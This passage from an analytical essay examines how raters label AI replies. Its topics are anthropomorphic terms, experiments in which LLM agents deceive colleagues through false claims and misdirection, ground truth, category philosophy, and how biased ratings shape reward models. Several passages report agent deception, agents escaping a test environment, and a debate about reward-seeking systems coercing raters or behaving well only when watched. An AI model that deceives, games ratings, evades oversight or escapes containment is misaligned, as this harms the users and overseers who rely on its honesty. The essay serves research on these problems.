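Researchers also describe models in human terms outside scheming research. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common this is in 158,847 computer science abstracts. They blanked out each mention of a system and used a small language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". The share of abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it reached 48%. The method detects only how the writers described their systems, not whether they believed the systems had minds.

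Ibrahim and Cheng object to the vocabulary because it can narrow the search for causes and remedies. A team that treats deception as a trait of the model may overlook the training examples or prompt that produced a particular reply. They also argue that people label an output a hallucination when they don't find it useful, rather than when it is incorrect. The claim is too general, since the HalluScoring raters checked responses against verified answers. It is more convincing for sycophancy, where a rater has to decide how much agreement with the user is too much.

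Kambhampati and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to calling the text that a model writes before its answer "thinking", because there is little evidence that it works like human thought. This matters for raters who read the text to find out what a system intended.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against dismissing a model's way of doing something because people do it differently. A rater shouldn't rule out deception just because a system has no human mind. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves accept that human terms are often useful and don't want researchers to abandon them.

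### The reply from prediction

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) answer the criticism in *Trilemma* by following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can treat something as having beliefs and goals if this helps to predict its behaviour. Someone who identifies an AI agent's goal from the first half of its work can forecast the second half far better than someone who doesn't. Taraz and colleagues therefore speak of goals and deception without claiming that the agents have the mental states a person would have.

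The paper's experiment makes the argument plausible. AI agents represented four employees who were dividing up work in a simulated office chat. Private messages showed that two of them, Alice and Carol, wanted to avoid a colleague, Bob, because of past harassment. One of the two had to work with him, and other agents kept asking for reasons. Nobody had told the agents to deceive. An agent could give a misleading reason, reveal the private one, refuse to explain, or give up the preferred task.

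Of 140 agents running on seven openly available models, 135 tried to get the task without Bob. Their labels were as follows.

| Label | Agents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 41 | The agent gave a reason that contradicted information it had already read |
| Misdirection | 66 | The agent used true statements to present a substitute for the real reason |
| No deception | 28 | The agent gave no misleading reason, or sent no message |

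A rater looking only for false statements would have missed the 66 cases of misdirection, about 60% of the deceptive agents.

A further experiment tested whether the goal explained the behaviour. Alice's agent could accept a 4 p.m. request from another colleague, George, then cite it as the reason for missing Bob's meeting. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in eight of ten runs. When the researchers removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, agents usually asked George to move the appointment. This comparison is much better evidence of a goal than the excuse alone, because an agent with a real scheduling conflict would have sent the same message.

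A goal that predicts behaviour in one task may not predict it in another. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement, while every Kimi K3 agent made at least one. When agents had a ready-made excuse, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the most deceptive models, while Kimi K3 used the excuse in at most two of ten runs. Stricter secrecy instructions in the excuse experiment may explain part of the change. Either way, the label "deceptive" fit agents' behaviour in a particular situation better than it fit a model.

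The label "lie" is also hard to apply to these results. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. Of those 20, 18 then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended by treating the claim as true. A label based on belief would depend on which paragraph of the reasoning the rater took as the agent's view. Taraz and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting false claims and misdirection rather than lies.

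This defence of human terms works well in a paper that defines them. It is weaker when a label is used outside the paper, because someone who later reads "deceptive" in a dataset may take it as a finding about intent. Gupta and colleagues observe that readers often draw such conclusions from studies that recorded only behaviour.

### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, proposes separating text that looks deceptive from a process that selects text because it misleads. He imagines a program that tosses two coins. One determines whether the program prints that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it prints that it will admit this or hide it. A quarter of the time, the program prints that it will make the trade and hide it. This text looks deceptive, but the program did not select it because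 it would mislead anyone.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one by a random draw, so it can give the true answer the higher probability and still produce the false one. Shkolnikov distinguishes four claims people make about misleading replies and tests each on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Result |
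|---|---|---|
| The model had settled on an answer earlier | The answer existed before anyone asked about it | After an instruction to choose an option secretly, later answers varied across all ten options; when the prompt supplied a choice, the models gave it about 99.9% probability |
| The model favoured the false answer | The probabilities of both answers before the random draw | Where the draw could produce a false answer, it did so about a fifth of the time, even in cases where the model favoured the truth |
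| The model favoured the false answer because it would mislead | A change in preference when the recipient already knows the truth | Preference for concealment was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 in Qwen when the recipient didn't know |
| The model came up with the deceptive strategy itself | Evidence that neither the prompt nor the training supplied it | Unresolved; spelling out the strategy raised concealment by 48 and 24 points compared with giving only a goal and a motive |

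The test of what the recipient knows comes closest to the ordinary meaning of deception. If a model conceals something mainly from people who don't already know it, the reply's effect on their beliefs probably helps to explain why the model gave it. But the effect of the recipient's knowledge depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

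Shkolnikov's last requirement, that a deceptive goal belong to the model itself, may be impossible to meet. Everything a language model does comes from its training, its input and chance, so a critic can always trace a strategy to one of them. He concludes that no existing experiment has met the requirement. Whether the goal is the model's own matters for whether the model is an agent in its own right. But a person who follows someone else's plan to mislead a customer still deceives the customer, so a rater can decide whether a reply was deceptive without settling that question.

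Developers can act on an AI system's behaviour before they have evidence of its cause. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Shkolnikov considers this strong evidence of dangerous ability and poor control, but not of deceptive intent, because the prompt gave the agents their objective. Gupta and colleagues similarly hold that behaviour alone can justify monitoring and disclosure, while claims about its cause require experiments.

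### What a rater can label from the text

A rater who sees only the reply can record whether it presents a claim as fact, expresses doubt or reads like fiction. To label a claim false, the rater also needs a reliable source. The rater can use the same source to apply "hallucination" if the guideline names that source and defines the label by what the reply contains. To apply *HAD*'s "factual recall error", the rater also needs to know what caused the error.

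A rater who can see the whole record, including hidden instructions and any documents the system read, can mark a reply that contradicts information the system had. Taraz and colleagues identified false claims this way. This label is usually the closest a rater can get to "lie" from a transcript, but the system may still have misread the document or taken the request as an invitation to role-play.

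A model's written reasoning can strengthen the case for labeling a response deceptive, particularly if it states a plan to mislead. The absence of a stated plan is only weak evidence of honesty, and Smith and colleagues warn that raters who rely on such statements will mark any unstated deception as honest. Many companies keep their models' full reasoning private. Taraz and colleagues could not check it for the two closed models in their main experiment, so their counts of misdirection for those models are not directly comparable with their counts for the other models.

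Applying the label "deception", in the sense of misleading someone for a purpose, generally requires evidence from more than one conversation. Researchers have to run the system again with a recipient who already knows the truth, or without the supposed motive, and see whether the reply changes. The label "scheming" requires similar tests across several situations, along with evidence that the system is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.

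A guideline for ordinary raters could therefore replace "lie" with "contradicts information the system had", and "deceptive" with "likely to leave the user with a false belief". Raters would still need judgement to apply these labels, but they wouldn't have to guess what the system believed or wanted. Researchers could use the labelled replies to decide which cases to test for deception.

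## Whether an unsuitable category can make a label wrong

A guideline that replaces "lie" with "contradicts information the system had" reduces some of the guesswork for raters, but raters can follow it carefully and still produce labels that someone calls wrong. The critic might mean that the rater broke a rule, that the rule doesn't capture the target concept, that the question assumes something false, or that the category groups cases that should be separate. These problems need different remedies, and not all of them make the label false.

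### Four complaints about one reply

One chatbot in the Euro 2024 example answered "Spain, on 13 July 2024 in Munich", which names the right winner but the wrong date and city. Suppose the chatbot consulted no source. Four hypothetical projects could each give this reply a label that someone objects to.

| Complaint | Question or rule | Recorded label | Is the label false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater broke the rule | Mark "error" if any stated fact is wrong | No error | Yes |
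| The rule misses the target concept | Mark a reply "unhelpful" if it contains two or more errors | Unhelpful | Yes, if it reports helpfulness; no, if it reports only the result of the rule |
| The question assumes something false | Which source did the reply misread, the user's document or a web page? | A web page | It isn't true, and neither is the other answer |
| The category groups cases that belong apart | Does the reply contain a factual error? | Yes | No, but it may mislead |

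A rater who marks "no error" has overlooked the date and the city. A second rater or a quick search would correct the label.

The label "unhelpful" comes from a rule much like the earlier one that counted mistakes. The label is true if it means "contains at least two errors" but false if it means that the reply didn't help the user. The rater vouches only for the number of errors, but a developer who trains a model to be helpful relies on the second meaning. A rater can therefore apply the rule correctly and still supply a false label. The mistake lies with whoever wrote the rule or treated its result as a measure of helpfulness.

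Scientific labels can have the same problem. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, describe a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the spot from before and after the impact. Some recent craters probably had no earlier image, so they were labelled "not fresh" whatever they looked like. That label is true if it means "we can't date this crater" but false if it means "this crater is old". Someone who downloads the labels without the definition will probably assume that they describe the craters' age.

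A popular dataset for testing classifiers has a similar problem. It divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous using descriptions from a field guide, and its maker put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. This is a sensible precaution for someone picking mushrooms, but as a statement about toxicity, the label is false for any mushroom in that group that is safe to eat. Högberg and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility, so later users can't find the doubtful labels.

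If a reply gets only the date wrong, "yes" is a true answer to the question about factual errors. It causes trouble only when the project gives the same label to a reply that names England as the winner or recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. Suppose users complain about 30% of replies with the wrong winner and 2% of replies with only the wrong date, and a dataset contains equal numbers of each. Someone who knows only that a reply contains an error would estimate a 16% chance of a complaint, which is too low for a wrong winner and too high for a wrong date.

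Merging categories can also make a classifier look better. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74% of the time. They then merged the types into five broader classes and trained a new model, which was right 92% of the time. Merging could produce this improvement even if the new model recognised terrain no better than the first. If 18 of the first model's 26 percentage points of error came from confusing types that now share a class, its judgements would also score 92%. The labels could all be true under either set of classes, but Högberg and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which set is right without knowing its use. A mission planner choosing a landing site, for example, may or may not need the distinctions lost in merging.

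### Questions with no true answer

The question about the misread source has a different fault, because the chatbot didn't read any source. In "On Referring" (1950), the philosopher P. F. Strawson discussed sentences with this fault, such as "The king of France is wise", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell had argued in 1905 that such a sentence is false because it claims, in part, that a king exists. Strawson replied that someone who said it today would say nothing true or false, since the question of the king's wisdom doesn't arise.

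Philosophers now call the assumption that France has a king a presupposition. A presupposition usually remains when the sentence is negated, so "The king of France is not wise" also seems to presuppose a king. Similarly, "the reply misread a web page" and "the reply misread the user's document" both presuppose that the reply misread something.

Russell would call both answers false, while Strawson would say that neither is true or false. On both views, a rater who must pick one can't record a true answer. Their disagreement matters if the people running a project treat rejecting one answer as support for the other. With only two options, they might record "not the user's document" as "a web page", although the chatbot never opened one.

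The same problem can go unnoticed when the label is "no". Suppose the form asks, "Did the reply correct its misreading of the source?" Russell noticed that denials of this kind can be read in two ways. A rater might choose "no" because there was no misreading to correct, which is true of the Euro 2024 reply. A developer might take the same label to mean that the chatbot misread a source and didn't correct the mistake, which is false.

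Rejecting a question's assumption differs from rating indeterminacy, where more than one answer is reasonable. A rater who rejects the assumption accepts none of the answers, so a form that collects response sets helps only if it lets raters leave every option unticked.

Strawson later accepted that some sentences with a failed presupposition seem plainly false, such as "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France". Philosophers and linguists still disagree about which of these sentences are false and which are neither true nor false. A rating project doesn't need to settle the question, because it has no use for a label that isn't true, whether or not the label counts as false.

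A question can also fail because it doesn't suit the kind of thing the rater is judging. A form that requires an accuracy score from 1 to 5 makes little sense for a nonsense poem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the tradition of listing the most general kinds of thing that exist from the tradition of looking for differences between categories to diagnose confusions. A guideline writer needs only the second, more modest kind of work, because they can decide that some poems make no factual claims to check without settling what a poem ultimately is.

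### Who can call a label mistaken

No one can say whether a rule misses its target until the project knows what it wanted from its raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles a project might want raters to play. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, they may provide evidence about a fact or a community's views, or they may exercise authority.

Suppose a rater marks a chatbot's quotation from a song as offensive, and the designers disagree. The table shows what their disagreement would mean under each role. Coyne states the first case directly, and the others follow from the account.

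| Role | What the label should do | What the designers' disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Match the answer that the designers would give | The label is mistaken, and the designers can overrule it |
| Giving evidence about a fact | Help to establish something that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Either side could be mistaken, and the better evidence decides |
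| Giving evidence about a community's views | Help to estimate what people in the community think | Very little, because the designers' taste is poor evidence of the community's |
| Exercising authority | Help to decide what the system should do | The designers still have a reason to comply |

A rater can give evidence about a community in two ways. If the form asks whether most people would find the lyric offensive, a rater who answers "yes" is wrong if most people wouldn't. The project might instead ask a sample of raters meant to represent the community whether the lyric offends them. A rater who is offended and says so is then correct even if nobody else is offended, because the answer describes only that rater's reaction. The project can still be wrong about the community if the sample is too small or unrepresentative.

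A rater with authority is more like a legislator. Others can consider a legislator's vote unwise or challenge how it was counted, but the vote isn't an incorrect report of an earlier fact. Coyne limits this freedom by requiring that a label of "harmful" still express a reasonable view of harmfulness, so a rater who marks weather forecasts harmful because they mention rain has not exercised authority over the concept.

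Published projects have given the same words different roles. The researchers who trained InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room and, when hiring, marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In an Anthropic project from the same year, the researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne classes the first project as extension and the second as evidence. A rater's unusual idea of harm could therefore be a mistake in the first project but useful independent evidence in the second.

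The roles can also be unclear within one project. OpenAI's instructions told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose view of harm to apply. One rater might follow what seemed to be company policy while another followed their own conscience. If they disagreed, neither would clearly have broken the instructions. Coyne calls this fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low.

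#### Whether raters can have authority at all

Coyne considers three objections to the idea that raters have authority. One is that "authority" is too grand a word for people clicking buttons. Coyne answers that the word means only the ability to give others a somewhat binding reason, even when they disagree and have learned nothing new. Authority in this sense need not involve commands.

Another objection is that raters who judge harmfulness can only give developers evidence that something is harmful. Coyne responds that many questions are so open, and many cases so hard, that answering them is closer to making a decision than to reporting a fact. Raters asked to choose the preferred reply need not be giving evidence about anything. Coyne's argument works better for preferences than for a question such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, where a vote would not change the answer.

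The third objection is that designers choose the questions, pay the raters and decide how to combine the results, so raters can't have authority over them. Coyne compares rating projects to governments that set up independent agencies and then leave them alone. The comparison holds only if the company leaves the raters alone. Coyne also requires that the raters be a random or representative sample of the population and that the company consent to their authority, which it seldom does explicitly.

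Few existing projects seem to meet these conditions. Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discipline and Label*, report that annotation workers rarely get to question the labels they have to apply. Coyne warns that a company could claim to defer to the public while keeping control of the outcome, and so appear less responsible for harmful outputs than it is.

#### Separate roles for separate qualities

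Projects can't always solve the problem by combining roles. A group of raters can't represent the public independently if the company removes everyone who disagrees with its designers. Extension and evidence can also conflict, because the designers may be wrong about the fact in question. These two roles are compatible if the designers want to follow the facts or the community's opinion, and they should then choose raters who know those things. Authority and evidence are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select jurors.

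Coyne therefore recommends splitting an overall judgement into separate qualities and choosing the raters, question, checks and method of combining answers for each. The project needs evidence from people who know medicine to judge whether a medication dose is accurate. It needs to find out what the community thinks to judge whether words in popular music are offensive. The designers can decide whether the chatbot should sound excited or neutral, since no fact settles this and the product is theirs.

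Political questions are more contentious. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne would let representative raters decide whether the chatbot should refuse, because that decision affects democratic legitimacy. Critics could object that a majority shouldn't be able to stop a chatbot from stating a plain fact. Even under Coyne's proposal, a "refuse" label would be a decision about what the chatbot should do and would not make the election result any less certain.

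Rating the qualities separately costs more, and a developer still has to decide how much each one counts. Coyne replies that every reward model already weights the qualities, usually implicitly, and that people can ask who should set the weights just as they ask who should rate each quality. This reply does not settle who should set the weights. If the designers and the public disagree about how much accuracy matters compared with tone, they may also disagree about whose opinion should decide.

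### The view that labels are correct only within a scheme

Coyne's account allows for facts that could prove everyone in a project wrong. Some researchers are more sceptical that a right answer exists apart from the scheme. They usually discuss "ground truth", the reference answers that developers use to train and test a model. Smart and colleagues write about annotation workers in general, and Högberg and colleagues cover machine learning datasets of all kinds. Högberg and colleagues mention RLHF only briefly, to repeat a warning that the 40 contractors who helped train InstructGPT did not represent everyone the model would affect.

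Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth. Someone has to choose the problem, the instruments, the experts and the categories, and different choices would produce different reference answers. They want dataset makers to explain these choices, build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results. They also propose the term "situated reliability" for the idea that a dataset can be reliable in one setting without being reliable everywhere.

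Jaton's *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021) explains why machine learning needs such choices. A program that learns to find faces in photographs needs an outside source to define the right answers. For one dataset of 32,203 images, a person drew boxes around the faces and two others checked them. Those boxes determine whether the program's answers count as correct. Jaton therefore calls a learning algorithm without bias an oxymoron, using "bias" to mean any outside source of direction, not just prejudice. The paper leaves reinforcement learning aside, so applying the argument to reward models extends it beyond what the paper covers.

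These writers are right that a model's score is relative to a set of labels. If the boxes in the face dataset missed every face in profile, a program that found those faces would lose points. The missing boxes would change only the score, because the photographs would still contain those faces and the program would still have found them.

In the crater example, Högberg and colleagues write that some "genuinely fresh" craters probably received the label "not fresh". They can say this only if a crater's age doesn't depend on the catalogue's definition. Their best examples of misleading ground truths therefore rely on facts that are independent of the ground truth.

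They also tell people who consider datasets the best available representations of natural facts that other choices would have led to a different dataset. This shows that people made choices, but not that all the choices were equally accurate. They tell those who treat experts as neutral instruments that medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier assessments. Such disagreement is a good reason to distrust a single expert's label, but it doesn't mean there is no right answer. Two radiologists can disagree about a tumour that a biopsy later shows to be malignant.

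Smart and colleagues go further and write that ground truth in computer science doesn't exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. This is plainly true of the dataset, which wouldn't exist without them. Whether it is also true of what the labels describe depends on the subject. Smart and colleagues are mainly interested in social categories, which change as people adopt or resist them. Whether a word is an insult, for example, depends on how people use and hear it, but where the Euro 2024 final was played doesn't depend on what developers or annotators think.

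The most extreme version is in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (Yang, 2026), which proposes that developers assume that no true answer exists as an object accessible to everyone. Yang allows this assumption even where a true answer physically exists. In one application, finding bicycle lanes in street images, Yang assumed that the true answer didn't exist for a non-expert. This assumption could be useful for working with several imperfect labels. But a person who can't recognise a bicycle lane doesn't know enough to do so, and a cyclist could still find the lane.

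### Davidson's argument against rival schemes

Philosophers have debated a much broader version of this view, conceptual relativism, which holds that truth itself depends on a conceptual scheme. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued that the doctrine makes no clear sense. He was writing about languages and scientific theories, but rating schemes are a good test of his argument because their categories are easy to compare.

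Relativists think that two schemes can differ so deeply that nobody could translate statements from one into the other. Davidson asks what would show that something was such a scheme. Relativists usually say that a scheme either organises the world or fits our experience of it. Organising a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it. Organising the world likewise requires things to arrange, and if two schemes arrange the same things, their users have enough in common to start translating.

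Saying that a scheme fits experience doesn't help either. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so a foreign scheme would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. We can't understand truth in another language without translation. To explain when "Schnee ist weiss" is true, an English speaker has to say that it is true if snow is white, which translates the German sentence. The relativist therefore can't explain what it would mean for an untranslatable scheme to be true.

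Davidson next considers schemes that differ only in part. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, but if they have good eyesight and a clear view, they more likely use the word "yawl" differently from us. To decide, we have to assume that the friend is right about most other things, because someone who might be wrong about everything would give us no clue to what their words mean. Davidson concludes that no general principle can separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs.

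The Cisco raters who didn't flag film piracy as a crime might likewise have believed that such downloads are legal, or they might have known the law but used "crime" only for something more serious. The labels alone fit both explanations. But a project, unlike Davidson's sailor-watcher, has a written definition and can ask the raters what they meant. If the constitution lists piracy as a crime, the labels break its rule in either case, but a lesson in copyright law would help only the raters who thought the downloads were legal.

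Davidson's conclusion also explains how two schemes can give opposite labels without contradicting each other. AEGIS and OpenAI treat an old shoplifting confession differently, but anyone can read both definitions and state the difference in ordinary English. Similarly, the word "gift" on a box means a present in English and poison in German, but the language of the label doesn't affect whether the box contains poison. Davidson writes that the truth of sentences is relative to language and still "as objective as can be".

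The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a world with three simple objects. Someone who also counts every combination of them as an object will say that it contains seven. Putnam took such cases to show that we can't say how many objects exist until we have chosen a scheme. Similarly, one rater could find two errors in "13 July 2024 in Munich" by counting wrong facts, while another could find one by counting faulty sentences. Each number is correct for its unit, and each rater can explain the other's. Once raters have chosen what to count, the reply determines the correct number.

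Thomas Nagel objected to Davidson's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that there could be truths humans will never be able to understand, just as people with a permanent mental age of nine could never understand some of the physics that adults have discovered. If so, our failure to translate a scheme wouldn't show that it had no truths to express. Philosophers also disagree about what follows if Davidson is right. In *Is Internal Realism a Philosophy of Scheme and Content*, Evan Thompson explains that Davidson took the rejection of schemes to support realism, the view that the world makes our statements true or false independently of what we think. Richard Rorty thought it allowed philosophers to drop the argument between realists and their opponents. Thompson criticises Putnam for still relying on the idea of a scheme.

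These disputes concern schemes that nobody could translate. They offer little help to someone who defends a doubtful rating as correct within its scheme, because anyone can ask what the label means and whether that is what the project wanted to know. But Davidson's argument doesn't settle which of two clear definitions the project should adopt.

### Whether a category itself can be mistaken

Theodore Sider argues in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) that people can say only true things and still describe the world badly. He imagines a universe filled with fluid, with a vertical boundary between a red half and a blue half. Its inhabitants ignore this boundary and draw a diagonal one, calling everything on one side "bred" and everything on the other "rue". Everything they call bred is bred, so they apply their words correctly. But Sider thinks they have the wrong concepts, because their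 words don't follow the real division between red and blue.

Sider is mainly concerned with the most basic description of reality, which is unlikely to include "harassment". Davis (2019), in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, makes a similar case for everyday categories. A useful word lets the listener predict things the speaker didn't mention. Someone who hears that an animal is a bird can guess that it hatched from an egg. According to Davis, a category is mistaken if it doesn't reflect any such pattern, although more than one category may reflect a real pattern. If a company gave all its staff the title of vice president, the title wouldn't help anyone predict what they do.

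Some rating categories have this weakness. In the prompt datasets that Mishra and colleagues tested, the label "malicious" indicated that a prompt came from a collection of attacks, but it poorly predicted whether a model's reply would be harmful. By Davis's standard, the category is at fault even if every label is true by the category's definition.

People who hold the opposing view judge categories by their purpose. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap described what he called explication, in which a scientist replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He gave the example of zoologists replacing the everyday concept of a fish with one that leaves out whales. A good replacement should stay close to the old concept, have exact rules, support many general statements and be as simple as the other requirements allow. Carnap thought it made no good sense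 to ask whether a replacement was right or wrong, only whether it was more satisfactory than another.

By Carnap's four tests, the definition of an unhelpful reply as one with at least two errors is exact and simple but has two problems. It strays far from the ordinary meaning of "unhelpful", since it would count a useless reply with no errors as helpful, and it probably supports few general statements about what users will do next. A designer who named the category "two or more errors" would avoid the first problem but not the second.

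The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories" (2014; recorded by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). The essay opens with people who argue that the Bible is wrong because it calls the whale that swallowed Jonah a big fish. Alexander answers that the ancient Hebrews would not have been wrong to call a whale a fish even if they had sequenced the genomes of every sea creature. He compares categories to national borders. In a passage that appears in *Borders Are Subjective*, he accepts that some ways of dividing Israel and Palestine would be much more stupid than others, but says that the stupid ones would fail to achieve people's goals and "would not be false".

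Davis accepts that ancient sailors had good reason to want a word that covered salmon, sharks and dolphins, and that a translator might reasonably render it as "fish". But Davis objects to the further claim that people can define a word any way they like. A later essay, *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, considers the reply that dolphins really do resemble fish and that only specialists care about ancestry. A defender of ancestry can answer that ancestry predicts far more. Someone who knows that dolphins are mammals can expect them to have lungs, warm blood and milk, while knowing that they live in the sea mainly helps predict their shape and how they move.

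Ancestry isn't the only basis for classifying animals. Taylor (2019) argues in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* that the right classification depends on the interests of the people who use it. The philosopher John Dupré observes in the MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* that "whale" is itself a biologically arbitrary category. Dolphins are more closely related to toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales, but people don't ordinarily call dolphins whales because they aren't big enough. People who insist that a whale is not a fish are therefore correcting one category that doesn't follow ancestry by using another that doesn't either.

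Alexander and Davis partly agree. Alexander accepts that a category can serve its purpose badly, and most purposes require some ability to predict. For example, a developer who wants to block dangerous replies needs a category whose members are dangerous. Davis accepts that people with different interests can need different categories. They disagree most clearly about categories that serve their purpose without following any pattern that exists apart from it.

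Suppose a company creates a category called "send to the legal team" that covers a request for a film download, a cocktail recipe from a country that restricts alcohol and a customer's threat to sue. The guideline states what the category covers, and everyone who uses the labels has read it. Carnap and Alexander would not object if the category helps the lawyers do their work. Davis could accept it as a label for what the company will do next, but would object if someone treated it as a natural group of risky messages. Sider could say that it misses the important divisions between the messages. None of them would have grounds to call a correctly applied label false.

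If the company instead names the category "illegal content" and publishes the number of cases, a reader will assume that all of them involved a crime. A threat to sue is not illegal, so that label is false as the reader will understand it, even though the rater followed the company's definition. The published number is therefore wrong, even if philosophers still disagree about whether the original category was mistaken.

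## What a model learns from unsuitable categories

Developers train a reward model on replies and their labels, without the guideline that defines the categories. The model learns whatever pattern best predicts the labels, including any pattern that an unsuitable category creates. The damage therefore depends more on whether the errors follow a consistent pattern than on how many labels are wrong.

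### Random errors and errors built into a scheme

One chatbot answers the Euro 2024 question with "I'm not sure", and another wrongly names England. Suppose that a share p of careful raters prefers the honest reply, and that a share e of all labels flips at random because raters click the wrong button. The honest reply then wins if a rater prefers it and the label doesn't flip, or if a rater prefers the other reply and the label does flip:

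recorded share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

The table uses p = 80%. Its last column shows the score difference a reward model would learn from the recorded share under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Source of error | Recorded share for the honest reply | Honest reply's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% of labels flip at random | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% of labels flip at random | 56% | 0.24 |
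| The guideline says that a reply naming no winner loses, and raters slip 10% of the time | 10% | −2.20 |

Random flips shrink the honest reply's lead but don't reverse it as long as the flip rate e is below one half. More ratings make up for the lost signal. With 40% flips, the majority of 101 ratings favours the honest reply about 89% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 ratings almost always does.

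In the last row, more ratings make the result worse because the developer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. With 100 ratings, a project would estimate the honest reply's share at 10%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. With 10,000 ratings, the margin shrinks to 0.6 points, but the estimate is still 70 points below the true figure of 80%.

The overall error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons, 500 of them between a justified "I'm not sure" and a wrong guess. If the guideline makes raters choose the guess in all 500 and the other labels are right, only 5% of the labels are wrong, but the reward model learns to score guessing above admitting uncertainty. If another project has 20% of its labels flipped at random, its error rate is four times as high, but its reward model can still learn to rank replies correctly.

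Random errors do some harm even with unlimited data, because they shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. If 99% of raters reject a dangerous dose of medicine and 60% prefer a friendlier tone, the score difference for the dose should be about 11 times the difference for tone. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, it is only 6.5 times as large. A system that trades one quality against another would then give too little weight to the dose.

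### The dispute over biased ratings

People who disagree about the dangers of human feedback have drawn opposite lessons from research on wrong labels. In *and all the shoggoths merely players*, a dialogue posted on the forum LessWrong, a character called Simplicia makes the optimistic case. She points out that a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, and asks why biased human ratings wouldn't also cause only a small loss of performance.

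In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added up to 100 randomly chosen labels for each correct label in a set of digit images, and a network trained on them still recognised over 90% of new digits. A random label is right a tenth of the time, so with 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each of the nine wrong digits received about 10. This small lead was enough for the network to learn the right digits, but only with a lot of data. With 50 random labels for each correct one, it needed about 10,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy.

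Rolnick and colleagues also tried errors that favoured particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed about the same until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with unlimited data, some networks reach the best possible accuracy when errors favour no particular wrong label. With two possible labels, the proof requires fewer than half of the labels to be wrong, the same limit as in the formula above.

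The pessimistic view relies on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses at length. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best explanation of their ratings includes those errors. A model that learned the ratings perfectly would therefore learn a false account of what people want.

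The experiments are consistent with this. They show that a network can find the most common label for each kind of item despite a great many errors, but the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one. If most images of a 1 were labeled 7, the same ability would lead the network to call them 7. When every rater follows a rule that mislabels a kind of reply, the wrong label becomes the most common one for that kind, so robustness to random errors doesn't protect against an unsuitable category.

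Yudkowsky's argument leaves open how much harm the learned errors would do. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a few places would be catastrophic rather than a little less useful. The other accepts that small errors are tolerable if they are small everywhere, but sees a danger in situations where ratings are wildly wrong, because a system that searches hard for high scores will find those situations.

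The second participant also expects such a system to pursue high ratings rather than the quality they stand for, because pursuing ratings earns more reward whenever the two differ in training. A powerful system might then force raters to press the approval button. The first participant objects that raters would severely punish any such plan in training, and that a system might learn simple rules such as "don't hurt people" long before it could model the rating process in detail. The second replies that a system tested in a simulation could learn to avoid harm just to keep the real raters, outside the simulation, from marking it down.

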